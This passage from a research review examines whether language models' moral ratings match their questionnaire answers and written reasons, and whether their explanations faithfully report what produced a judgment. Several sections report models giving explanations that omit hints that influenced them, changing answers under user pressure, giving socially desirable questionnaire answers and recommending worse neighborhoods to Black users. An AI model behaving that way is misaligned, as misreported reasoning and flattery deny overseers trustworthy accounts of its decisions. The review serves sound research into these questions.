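Much of this could come from the scenes themselves. Models were less likely to favor reporting a family member, and the dictionary counts "family" as a loyalty word, so a reason that mentions the family relationship gets a loyalty match just for describing the scene. The dictionary also counts "theft", "fraud" and "law" as fairness words and "illegal" and "police" as authority words, and a model that recommends reporting a crime can hardly avoid such words. The researchers found the same patterns with Mformer, the trained classifier, so the patterns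 don't depend on the dictionary alone. But Mformer processed the same sentences, including the parts that describe the scene. Comparing verdicts only among scenes with the same culprit, such as a best friend, would remove part of the problem.

The dictionary can even count words that refer to considerations against the verdict. In one example, o3-mini predicted that people would not report a best friend for burglary. It cited loyalty and the pain of betraying a friend, and added that people may stay silent even if the act is clearly illegal. The dictionary found two loyalty words and one authority word, so the reason scored 67 percent loyalty and 33 percent authority. The authority score came from "illegal", which refers to a consideration that o3-mini predicted people would override.

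The three questions provide better evidence than the comparison of verdicts. The researchers asked all three about the same scenes, so words repeated from the scenes can't easily explain differences in the models' reasons. Models favored reporting in more than 90 percent of cases when asked what is right or what they would do themselves, but predicted that people would report only about half the time. They also used more loyalty words when explaining their predictions, so their vocabulary seems to depend on the verdict they are explaining. However, the predictions aren't the models' own moral judgments, and when a model explains why people would protect a friend, its loyalty words describe other people's motives. Fewer than one in ten of the models' own judgments opposed reporting, which leaves much less material for a comparison.

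A small check with human annotators raises more doubts about the care words. Four people selected the moral foundations they considered relevant in 80 scenes. The share of loyalty words in the models' predictions correlated with the annotators' choices at about 0.7, but the correlation for care was about −0.54. The models may have used care words such as "injury" to describe events in scenes where people saw other concerns as more important. The paper also describes its method inconsistently, reporting three runs for every prompt in the main text but only one in the appendix.

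The study supports the claim that models tend to use different moral words when they give different verdicts in the same answer as those words. It doesn't test whether the moral foundations rank in the same order in a model's judgments and its vocabulary, because a yes or no about reporting a crime doesn't produce a score for each foundation.

### Reasons that seem too good for the choice

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' reasons fit their choices, using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development instead of moral foundations. In the first two stages, people argue from punishment and self-interest, in the next two from social expectations and rules, and in the last two from abstract principles such as human rights. The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, using three versions of the prompt, and had another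 language model assign a stage to each of more than 600 responses.

By their count, 86 percent of the responses were at stage 5 or 6, while about half of human adults reason mainly at stage 4. They used Cramér's V to measure how closely the stage of the reason was related to the chosen action. It is 0 if two classifications are unrelated and 1 if one fully determines the other, and here it was 0.61. They concluded that most models' reasons and actions broadly fit together. In some models, however, they found "moral decoupling", where a model argues at stage 5 or 6 but chooses an action more typical of stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B.

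Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for a choice and don't determine the choice itself. In the best-known dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying and he can save her only by stealing a drug. Someone at stage 3 might say that a good husband would steal it, or that decent people don't steal. Someone at stage 6 might argue that life matters more than property, or that nobody may violate another person's rights even for a good cause. So no action belongs to stage 4 in itself, and a principled argument for obeying a rule can be coherent.

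Kasat and colleagues coded actions as either breaking or following a rule, and expected principled reasoning to go with breaking it. Their results show why this doesn't work. Nearly all models broke the rule in the trolley problem and in the dilemmas about stolen food and a broken promise, and nearly all followed it in the dilemma about whether a doctor should tell the truth. The researchers note that the choice seems to depend on the dilemma rather than the model. A model that argues for honesty because patients have a right to know about their own lives would look decoupled under this coding, even though it gives a principled reason for following a rule.

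The value of 0.61 is hard to interpret for the same reason. Cramér's V has no direction, so a strong association could also mean that stage 6 reasons go with the "wrong" choice. The measure also needs some variation in the stages, and it's unclear how much there was. In one table, 10 percent of the responses are at stage 4. A chart of the individual models shows stage 4 only for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o, at about 11 percent each, which would be less than 2 percent of all responses. If nearly every response is at stage 5 or 6, the association mostly reflects how these two stages differ. The researchers report that most models show no steady trend in their choices from stage 5 to stage 6.

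The labels also need checking. Three judge models gave similar average stages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but no human coders reviewed their labels. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may respond to language that sounds principled, because companies train both the judges and the tested models to produce it.

A simpler test of coherence would be to remove the choice from each response and ask people which choice the remaining reasons support. If readers guessed wrong much more often for some models than for others, the claim of decoupling would be better supported. The study shows that the models nearly always use principled language, but not that any of them contradict themselves.

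### The same verdict for different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared models' verdicts and reasons with those of people. They selected 500 items from ETHICS, an established collection of moral questions, taking 100 from each of its five parts. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, as did seven models. Three of the models were leading commercial systems at the time (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), and the other four were smaller open models.

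The three commercial models agreed with the majority of the annotators on 88 to 89 percent of the items. In the part of the collection on everyday wrongdoing, annotators and models also had to choose, from a list of ten, one or more principles that made an act wrong. The list included harm, truthfulness, keeping promises, justice and respect. In another part, they judged excuses for not doing something and classified what was wrong with each excuse. Because the reasons came from a list, the researchers did not need a dictionary to interpret them.

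The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that both sides chose by the number that at least one side chose. If an annotator picks harm and respect and a model picks harm and truthfulness, they share one principle out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. The first two rows of the table show this overlap. The last two rows show how often both sides chose the same option when only one was allowed.

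| | Two annotators | Annotator and model | Two commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for everyday wrongdoing | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles for excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| What was wrong with the excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Reason for verdicts about justice | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The models agreed with the annotators on 88 percent of verdicts, but the principles they chose overlapped by only 0.35. Machidon and colleagues conclude that people and models often reach the same judgment on different moral grounds. But most of the drop from verdicts to reasons also occurs among people, since the annotators agreed with each other on about 88 percent of verdicts and overlapped by only 0.42 on principles. Agreeing on one of two answers is easier than agreeing on a selection from ten principles. The method also favored agreement on verdicts, because the researchers compared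 the models' verdicts with the annotators' majority, which evens out individual quirks, but compared their principles with each annotator separately.

The differences all ran in the same direction, which is more convincing evidence. For everyday wrongdoing, the commercial models chose respect 25.7 percent of the time and the annotators 18.4 percent. The annotators more often chose truthfulness and keeping promises. The difference was much larger for excuses. The commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time, while the annotators most often objected that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9 percent).

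In one item, a driver is asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he answers that he isn't, because he stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant, because stealing a car has no bearing on whether one has to pay the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. The models apparently responded to the theft instead of the toll question.

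Here the models differ from people, but rejecting the excuse is reasonably consistent with calling it morally wrong. A model that rated disobedience as severely as people do but explained the rating in terms of harm would also differ from people without contradicting itself. This study tests only whether models' ratings match people's, not whether they match the models' own reasons.

It does offer some evidence about agreement between models. The commercial models agreed with each other on 91 percent of verdicts, and their choices of principles overlapped far more than people's did. So within this group of three, models with similar verdicts also tended to have similar reasons. But how well a model matched the annotators' verdicts was a poor guide to how well it matched their reasons. Claude and Gemini were almost tied on verdicts, at 0.889 and 0.887, but Gemini's reasons were considerably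 further from the annotators' reasons. Two of the open models, with verdict scores of 0.799 and 0.800, showed the same pattern. The comparisons cover only seven models, with no test of significance, and the five annotators had similar Central European backgrounds. Still, they are a reason not to read too much into Kirgis's chart, since models can be nearly level on one measure and far apart on the other.

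## Tests that compare questionnaires with ordinary answers

Researchers can collect a model's rating and its prose with separate prompts so that the rating doesn't shape the prose. In one prompt they ask for a number, and in the other they make an ordinary request, such as a parent's question about a daughter who took the car at midnight. A model is consistent across formats if the same values are prominent in both responses.

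Comparing questionnaires with ordinary answers is a stricter test than the one Kirgis used, because the model can't fit its prose to a number it hasn't given. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence of consistency, but disagreement is harder to interpret because the two prompts also differ in topic and task.

Earlier work mostly compared answer formats. Röttger and colleagues studied open-ended political opinions in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), and Li and colleagues (2025) compared rating scales with forced choices on personality tests. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* cites both as evidence that models' answers vary with the format. Researchers also have to decide which values an open-ended answer expresses. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, object that earlier studies often relied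 on tasks that nobody had independently checked for a link to the value being studied.

### Matching replies to values

Song and colleagues used a set of replies from *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) in their own study, which they have since revised. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each of 104 real queries, which came from people's chats with language models, Reddit posts and letters to the advice column Dear Abby. Han and colleagues had first asked GPT-4o for replies that expressed a particular value, but only about 11 percent of those replies matched the intended value.

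They then had 681 people rate how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each reply. The same people completed a personality test and a questionnaire on the ten values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include benevolence, tradition and power. A reply counted as a valid item for benevolence if people with higher benevolence scores tended to rate it as more similar to their own thoughts, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

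Dictionaries and human coders rely on what readers perceive in a text, which can be quite different from what people who hold a value agree with. When Han and colleagues applied their method to samples from two older datasets, only 5 percent of the items in one and 10 percent in the other matched their original labels.

Some of the new labels are probably wrong too. Ten values and 520 replies give 5,200 correlations. With 46 raters, a correlation of 0.3 or more in either direction occurs by chance about 4 percent of the time, so about 220 would reach that threshold even if no reply were related to any value. Han and colleagues found 549, so up to two-fifths of them could be due to chance.

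### Values in questionnaires and in replies

Song and colleagues tested eight open models, two each from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. The models answered two value questionnaires and two personality questionnaires, with the answer options in both orders. The researchers then calculated how likely each model was to write each reply from *Value Portrait* in response to its query. They used only replies with a positive correlation, and scored each value as follows:

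score for a value = average over queries of (average log P(reply | query) over the replies labeled with that value)

P is the probability of the whole reply, so log P is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Suppose one query has two benevolence replies, with log probabilities of −150 and −170, and another has one, with −200. The query averages are −160 and −200, and the benevolence score is the average of those, −180. Averaging all three replies directly would give about −173, because the first query would have twice the weight of the second.

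The researchers ranked the values by score within each model and compared this order with the order in its questionnaire answers. They therefore measured agreement within a model, but for Schwartz's values and personality traits instead of moral foundations. The table shows the average rank correlations, including a second version that divides each reply's log probability by its number of tokens:

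| Questionnaire compared with replies | Whole reply | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| Values, 40 items | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Values, 21 items | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Personality, 44 items | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Personality, 10 items | 0.11 | 0.14 |

By comparison, the two value questionnaires had a correlation of 0.74 with each other, and the two personality questionnaires 0.77. These are demanding benchmarks because the shorter tests are essentially abridged versions of the longer ones. Individual models also varied widely around the averages. On the 40-item value questionnaire, Qwen2.5-72B had a correlation of 0.72, while Qwen3-30B had one of −0.08.

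The agreement of about 0.3 for values depends on how the researchers accounted for the length of replies. If every token has a probability of 0.2, a reply of 100 tokens has a log probability of −161 and one of 120 tokens has −193. This difference of 32 comes only from length, and it is large compared with the gap of 43 between Qwen2.5-72B's highest and lowest value scores. Dividing the log probability by length reduces this problem, but the agreement for values then disappears, so it may have come partly from the length of the replies.

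Neither scoring method compares a reply with the other four replies to the same query. Benevolence had the highest whole-reply score in seven of the eight models, perhaps because the models favor kindness or because the benevolence replies are shorter or more predictable. Subtracting the average score of all five replies from each reply's score would help separate these explanations. Still, under both scoring methods, agreement between questionnaires and replies was significantly lower than agreement between questionnaires.

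Song and colleagues also checked whether items meant to measure the same value got similar scores. In the 40-item questionnaire, the intended value explained 53 percent of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 23 percent expected by chance. For the replies, it explained about 4 percent, no better than chance.

Wrong labels can't fully explain this. The researchers relabeled the replies using half of the human raters and averaged the ratings from the other half. The values explained 8.4 percent of the variation in these averages but only 2.2 percent of the variation in the models' log probabilities, where chance would give 2.3 percent. However, log probabilities depend more directly on length and phrasing than human ratings of similarity do, so a real preference in the models could be harder to detect. For personality traits, even the human ratings showed no clear pattern, so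 the models' lack of one means little.

People's questionnaire scores slightly predicted which replies they identified with. The researchers created the labels using data from four-fifths of the 559 participants and tested them on the rest. The partial correlation between a person's ratings and how well the replies matched their questionnaire profile was 0.06 for values and 0.03 for personality. These figures describe single ratings by individuals, so they aren't comparable with a correlation of 0.3 between two rankings of ten values. They show that the questionnaires and the replies are related, but not how closely a model's two rankings should match.

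Another limitation is that GPT-4o wrote the replies, so a model's score partly reflects how closely its style resembles GPT-4o's. To check whether the replies were plausible, Song and colleagues had each model write ten of its own replies to every query. For both Gemma models, all ten were more probable than any of the five fixed replies on at least half of the queries. The scores therefore show which fixed replies are less improbable for a model, which may not predict what it would write. The method also requires token probabilities, which outside researchers often can't get for closed models, and the study tested no closed models.

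### Recognizing what a question is about

Many questionnaire items practically name the trait they measure. One personality item, for example, asks whether the respondent has "a forgiving nature", an obvious sign of agreeableness. Song and colleagues therefore suspected that models answer consistently because they recognize the subject of the question.

They asked seven of the models whether each questionnaire item or reply measured a given value or trait, and scored the answers with F1, which is 1 only if a model finds every match and reports no false ones. Average scores were between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires, but only 0.09 for the replies. The prompts asked whether a questionnaire item "measures" a value, but whether a reply "primarily" measures it. This difference may have lowered the score for replies, because a reply can have several labels, but it is unlikely to explain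 such a large gap.

The researchers then rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to make their subject less obvious. For example, the statement that people should always follow rules, even when no one is watching, became a description of someone who waits at a red light at an empty intersection at 3 a.m. This change is similar to the step from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to the vignettes.

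For the personality items, the share of variation explained by the intended trait fell from 49 to 24 percent, with a drop in all eight models. For the value items, it fell from 53 to 43 percent, with a drop in only five models, which could be due to chance. Rewriting had also been less effective for the value items, lowering the models' recognition score only from 0.70 to 0.63. Agreement with the replies rose from 0.31 to 0.42 for values and from 0.26 to 0.46 for personality. The rise may be because the new items are harder to recognize, but they also describe concrete behaviour, which makes them more like everyday queries. The researchers checked the rewritten items with models and a text-similarity program, not with people, so some items may have become worse measures.

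Recognition matters because models, like people, can give socially desirable answers, which make the respondent look good. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. They measured two values, benevolence and universalism, and one personality trait, agreeableness. Questionnaire scores rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points, while scores based on the replies rose in seven and fell in five.

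Persona prompts had a similar effect. When the researchers told models to answer as a young person or a right-wing person, for example, scores on the 40-item value questionnaire mostly shifted in the direction European survey data predicts. The average match was 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.03 for the replies.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found signs of socially desirable answering in a much larger group of 50 models. Across 45 questionnaires, a single component explained 47 percent of the differences between the models' scores. Models at one end agreed more readily with statements about inner experience, such as feelings and bodily sensations, while models at the other end agreed more readily with socially desirable statements. Even closely related models could score very differently on this component,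 with GPT-5.4 at 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro at −10.34, the lowest of all the models.

This interpretation is only partial, since six properties of the items, as rated by people, explained 22 percent of the variation in how strongly the items were related to the component. Plisiecki and colleagues also didn't compare the questionnaires with the models' prose. But if moral questionnaires have the same problem, one model could score higher than another on care because it gives more socially desirable answers in general, without giving more caring advice.

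### Moral foundations and advice

The closest test for moral foundations is in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (preprint 2025, conference version 2026). The researchers compared 16 models' scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with their written advice on 227 dilemmas. In one, Julia's boss has deliberately left her colleagues out of an event, and she is unsure whether to tell them. Advice to keep quiet counts toward the authority foundation. GPT-4o labeled the action each model recommended, and its labels matched those of human annotators in 88 of 100 cases.

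For each foundation, the researchers tested whether models with higher questionnaire scores also gave more advice in line with that foundation. They found little such agreement across models, as the correlations were negative or weakly positive for all five foundations.

The test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. With 16 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant. The questionnaire scores were also unstable. Reversing the order of the answer options changed 28 to 60 percent of a model's answers.

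Some of the labels are also debatable. In one dilemma, a normally gentle dog has seriously injured a child, and putting it down counts as care. In another, reporting a colleague's poor performance to the manager counts as loyalty, presumably to the team, though many people would call it disloyal. A model could weigh suffering or loyalty heavily and still score low on these items.

The same study found stronger negative correlations for racism. Some models that scored low on a racism questionnaire recommended worse neighborhoods to Black users than to white users. The researchers suggest that blunt questions about sensitive topics may trigger safety training that a request for housing advice does not. They didn't test this explanation, but if correct, it would be another case of socially desirable answering.

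None of this measures moral vocabulary. A model could tell Julia to keep quiet because she might lose her job, and the advice would count toward authority even if it never mentioned respect for the boss. No study from 2026 or earlier appears to have compared moral foundation ratings from one prompt with the moral language of free answers to a different prompt, though the field is growing fast and one may exist. Han and colleagues mention the Moral Foundations Questionnaire only as a possible extension of their method.

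The dilemmas, the models' answers and the code from the advice study are already public. Researchers could use a classifier or human coders to score the wording of the advice, then compare the results with the models' questionnaire scores, without collecting new answers.

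## Whether the written reason shows what produced the judgment

Even if a model's moral ratings and moral vocabulary matched perfectly, its explanations could be wrong about where the ratings came from. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the rating, whereas consistency only requires that the rating and the text agree.

Suppose a model rates the curfew scene 4, and researchers then show it two altered scenes. In one, the father has allowed the drive, which removes the disobedience. In the other, the girl defies him but only sits in the parked car, which removes the danger. The new ratings show which of the two mattered, and the original comment can be right or wrong about it:

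| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent:** the comment is about disobedience, like the scene's label | The rating drops to 1 when the father allows the drive | The rating stays at 4 when the father allows the drive and drops when the car is parked |
| **Inconsistent:** the comment is about danger | The rating drops to 1 when the car is parked | The rating stays at 4 when the car is parked and drops when the father allows the drive |

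Comparing a model's ratings with the vocabulary of its comments shows whether the two match, but not whether the written reason produced the rating. The "moral decoupling" that Kasat and colleagues reported has the same limitation. In a scene about authority, a comment about danger counts as a mismatch even if danger did raise the rating, and a comment about disobedience counts as a match even if the model wrote it only to fit the rating.

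Most ratings probably have several causes. If each altered scene lowers the rating by one point, a comment that mentions only disobedience is incomplete but not false. The absence of words about a concern is also weak evidence that the concern played no part. In Kennedy and colleagues' study, people's loyalty scores were barely related to their use of loyalty words.

### How the number affects the comment

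Suppose a model gives "3" a probability of 0.6, "4" a probability of 0.3 and "2" a probability of 0.1. The software draws the 4 at random and adds it to the text. The model then computes the first word of its comment from the scene, the instructions and that 4. In another run, the software draws the 3, and the model computes its comment from that instead. The comment after the 4 might call the drive "reckless and deeply disrespectful", and the comment after the 3 might call it "disrespectful but understandable".

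Chance determined whether the model gave a 3 or a 4, so neither comment can explain that difference. Either could still explain why the model didn't give a 0. While writing the comment, the model can use the internal states it computed when it processed the scene, which the rating also depended on. If the father's orders raised the rating, that information is still available, but the model might not use it. It may be just as likely to write a remark that merely suits a 4.

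An answer also seems to influence a model more when the prompt presents it as the model's own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tended to keep its first answer when it was shown that answer, but far less so when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. The experiment did not examine how the model explained its answers.

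### Reasoning first

One way to test whether the order of reasoning and choosing matters is to reverse it. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared both orders in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), using 640 trolley problems in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can spare only one of two groups. The groups had one to five members and differed in age, gender, social status or fitness. The researchers prompted the models either to reason step by step and then choose, or to choose and then explain. The models came from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and other families, and newer models have since replaced them.

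Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight were consequentialist, meaning that they concerned outcomes, such as the number of lives saved. The other eight were deontological, meaning that they concerned duties and principles, such as treating all lives as equal. The judge's labels agreed fairly well with manual labels, with an F1 score of 0.82. The percentages below are calculated from the published differences between the two shares:

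| | Reasons before the choice | Explanations after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share, all dilemmas | 52.6% | 61.5% |
| Consequentialist share, age dilemmas | 68.2% | 78.8% |
| Consequentialist share, gender dilemmas | 42.9% | 49.9% |
| Preference for saving the larger group (0–1) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's abstract, reasoning before the choice favors deontological principles, but the overall average is nearly even and slightly consequentialist. The clearer result is the difference of nine percentage points between reasoning before the choice and reasoning after it.

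The order of choosing and reasoning also changed the choices, so the two sets of reasons are partly for different decisions. A model that spares one doctor instead of five criminals may cite the doctor's future contribution to society, which counts as a consequentialist reason. Samway and colleagues suspect that models that choose first rely on learned associations with such groups and then justify the choice by its outcomes. Comparing only the dilemmas in which a model made the same choice in both orders would show how much the order affects the reasons themselves.

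Across models, the reasons correlated more strongly with the preference for larger groups when models gave them before choosing. The researchers take this as a sign that reasoning given before the choice is more faithful, though they note they can't establish causality. The correlations compare models, so they can't show that any particular explanation accurately describes what produced the decision.

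The shift also doesn't apply as clearly to reasoning models, which developers train to deliberate before they answer. Samway and colleagues compared six of them with similar standard models prompted to reason first. The reasoning models' deliberations were more consequentialist, by an average of 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Order also affects models' verdicts on everyday conflicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault. Four models judged 100 unaltered posts, once with the verdict first and once with the explanation first. Switching the order changed 22.8 percent of the verdicts, ranging from 13 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 30 percent for Qwen 2.5. By comparison, when the same prompt was run three times, the verdicts differed for about 8.3 percent of posts.

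The gap between those two figures is somewhat inflated because the 100 posts included equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, which underrepresented the most stable kind. Those verdicts, which blamed the other party, made up more than half of the full collection. Still, the result shows that putting reasons first may change the verdict, when the researcher wants to know what produced the original one.

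### Replacing the answer

Researchers could instead keep the order and replace the rating. If a model rates a scene 1, they could change the 1 to a 4 in its unfinished answer and let it continue. It may point out the error, write a comment that fits a 1, or justify the 4. If it justifies the false 4s as fluently as its own ratings, the scene and the number are enough for it to write a convincing comment. That wouldn't prove that its ordinary comments are unfaithful, because a model that can justify ratings it didn't give may still explain its own faithfully.

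No study appears to have done this with moral ratings, but two use similar methods. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) replaces every occurrence of one word in a model's own reply with an unrelated word before the model continues. Judge models then record whether the continuation mentions the odd word, still gives the correct answer or becomes incoherent. A false rating would be harder to spot than an unrelated word, because a rating of 4 looks normal even when it is false.

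Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 15 models pick the better of two replies and explain their choice. Wu then calmly told them that they had preferred the other reply and asked what made it stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six in 4.1 to 33 percent. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 first praised Response B for steering the discussion toward practical steps. After the false claim, it praised Response A for staying focused and criticized B for introducing a tangent.

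Wu also ran a version in which the models first gave only their choice. Acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Wu concludes that models detect the switch by matching text rather than by monitoring themselves. That may be true of those four, but six models detected nearly every switch with or without their earlier explanation.

The original choice stayed in the conversation, so a model could check it, which it could not do if its rating had been replaced. Models may also have accepted the claim partly out of deference to the user. When Wu reported the choice correctly but openly pressed the models to change it, the median model did so 91.4 percent of the time.

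### Changing details that should not matter

Another test is to change a morally irrelevant detail and check whether the judgment changes. If it does, and the explanation never mentions that detail, the explanation has left out something that influenced the judgment.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited forum posts about conflicts by changing details such as the weather or location, removing a sentence, or adding an irrelevant one. These edits changed 7.5 percent of the models' verdicts, no more than random variation would. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view, without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3 percent. An explanation that discusses only the conflict leaves out the effect of the narration. The narration can be relevant, though, since a narrator's tone can be evidence of how he behaved.

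One of their cases shows how a written reason can omit what changed the judgment. A man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him "paternalistic", and DeepSeek V3 said he had not respected her autonomy. He treated her the same way in both versions, so these reasons can't explain the switch, although they may be part of why the models blamed him at all. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and the models' judgments of it were unusually unstable.

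Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested five small open models that compared summaries of a document. They added false labels about who or what had written each summary. They report that even when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 by their formula. The explanations would then be less alike than unrelated texts, which is implausible for explanations of the same verdict. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold.

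In another experiment, which is easier to interpret, they padded one summary with redundant text and again looked only at cases where the verdict stayed the same. The explanations changed by 0.14 to 0.18 when the models gave the verdict first, and by 0.22 to 0.28 when they had to go through a list of criteria before deciding. The change was only 0.08 to 0.11 when the models had to write notes with quoted evidence first and could not edit them afterwards. So reasoning first reduced the effect of the padding only when the evidence was fixed in advance. Part of this reduction may be because the last version asked for a one-sentence justification, which leaves less room for change. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and none of the tasks involved moral judgment.

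### What reasoning models mention

To test reasoning models, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as a note that the user favors answer B. If the model changes its answer to B, the hint probably influenced the answer. The researchers then count how often the model's reasoning mentions the hint in these cases.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that step-by-step explanations can leave out such influences, and Chen and colleagues found the same for reasoning models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a faithfulness rate of 39 percent for DeepSeek R1 from the 2025 work. Its own overall rates are much higher, but they depend on the classification method. A judge model classified 69.7 percent of the cases as faithful, compared with 82.6 percent for a combination of keyword rules and another model. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to please the user, the two methods differed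 by 43 percentage points.

Rates from studies with different methods are therefore hard to compare, though the ranking of the models in *Lie to Me* was the same with both methods. The study also found that models mention hints at different rates in their reasoning and in their visible answers, so a short comment next to a moral rating may omit something the model mentions in its longer reasoning.

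Researchers can easily add a hint to a prompt and recognize a mention of it in the model's comment. For example, they could tell a model that another rater gave the curfew scene a 1, then check whether its rating falls and whether its comment mentions the other rater. If the comment mentions the father's orders, it is harder to tell whether the model is acknowledging their influence or just summarizing the scene.

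Long deliberation doesn't guarantee a stable judgment. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found signs of checking or reconsidering in 45.8 percent of the reasoning texts they examined. When these signs appeared under all three versions of the prompt, the models' verdicts agreed across versions 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when the signs appeared under none. Difficult dilemmas probably cause both the reconsidering and the disagreement.

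### Looking inside the model

Altering the text shows which parts of a scene influence a rating. Researchers can also alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* did this with 14 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers expanded the moral foundations vignettes to about 200 scenes per foundation and recorded the activations after each scene. To get a "care" direction, for example, they subtracted the average activations for other scenes from the average for care scenes.

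They then added each direction to the activations while the models answered the newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose steadily as they added more of the direction and fell when they subtracted it. In four models, they repeated this with the ten sparse features closest to each direction. Sparse features come from a method that breaks activations into many simpler components. In 17 of 20 cases, these features had at least as strong an effect as the direction itself.

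The directions also helped distinguish Reddit comments about a foundation from comparison texts, even in models without instruction tuning. But the test was easy to pass. A direction counted as successful if a comment about its foundation scored higher than a comparison text more than 55 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent, and researchers picked the best layer of the network for each direction.

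The steering results show that these directions can change ratings, but not that a model's ordinary ratings depend on them. To test faithfulness, researchers could remove the care direction while a model rates the curfew scene. If the rating fell from 4 to 2 and the original comment had mentioned only obedience, the comment would have left out something that influenced the rating. The study's main results concern questionnaire scores, not written justifications.

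Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether "moral" components respond to moral content, to judgment by any kind of norm, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt. They wrote pairs of phrases with a better and a worse version. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one, and one etiquette pair contrasts greeting the host of a party with avoiding him. Other pairs were about prudence, aesthetics or the quality of evidence, and some involved no judgment of conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 remained.

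In each of 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers identified ten attention heads (parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words) that strongly affected moral answers. These heads were no more important for moral pairs than for pairs about other norms. Their share of the total effect was the same on both kinds of pairs when the prompt included the word "morally" (a ratio of 1.00), and slightly smaller on moral pairs when it didn't (0.90). Disabling the heads reduced the models' preference for the better version by about a fifth on moral pairs and slightly more on the others.

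The sparse features that seemed moral mostly responded to the word "morally". When the prompt ended with that word, the features were 70 to 99 percent as active for descriptive phrases, such as one about a harvest after steady rain, as for moral ones. Without it, they were nearly inactive. A researcher who includes the word in a prompt could therefore mistake a reaction to the word for moral reasoning.

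The models distinguished morality from other standards. When they completed the words "is a matter of", they favored the annotators' standard 81 to 92 percent of the time. But this information had little effect on their judgments. Removing the direction that carried it weakened moral judgments by only 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight models tested this way.

A model might therefore correctly write that mocking a child is a moral matter and not just bad manners, even though this distinction barely affected its verdict. This is an inference, because Liga and colleagues did not collect explanations. They also grouped harm, fairness, loyalty and other concerns together as moral, so their results can't show whether judgments about care and authority depend on different parts of a model.

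The two studies are compatible. Amplifying a direction for care can change a model's rating, while the model's ordinary judgments depend mostly on a general mechanism for telling good from bad.

### People's reasons

People's explanations have similar problems. In Haidt's 2001 social intuitionist model, people usually make moral judgments quickly and come up with reasons later. Haidt allowed that private reflection can change a judgment, but he thought this was rare and gave a larger role to people's influence on one another's intuitions.

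Wu summarizes earlier experiments that fit this view. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned its position as a reason. In others, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to moral and political questions. People noticed only a third to a half of the changes, and some then defended positions they had not taken. These reversal experiments are close to the replacement test, which nobody seems to have run on models' moral ratings.

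Pizarro and Bloom replied to Haidt in 2003 that reasoning can shape intuitions in advance, for instance when people deliberately take someone else's perspective. Other critics questioned his best-known evidence, a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and with contraception. Many people condemn the act and mention possible harm, although the story rules it out. Haidt took this as a sign that they were inventing reasons. But Royzman, Kim and Leeman found in 2015 that many participants didn't believe the act would be harmless, so the reasons they gave may well have been what made them condemn it.

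## What agreement and divergence imply for measuring a model's values

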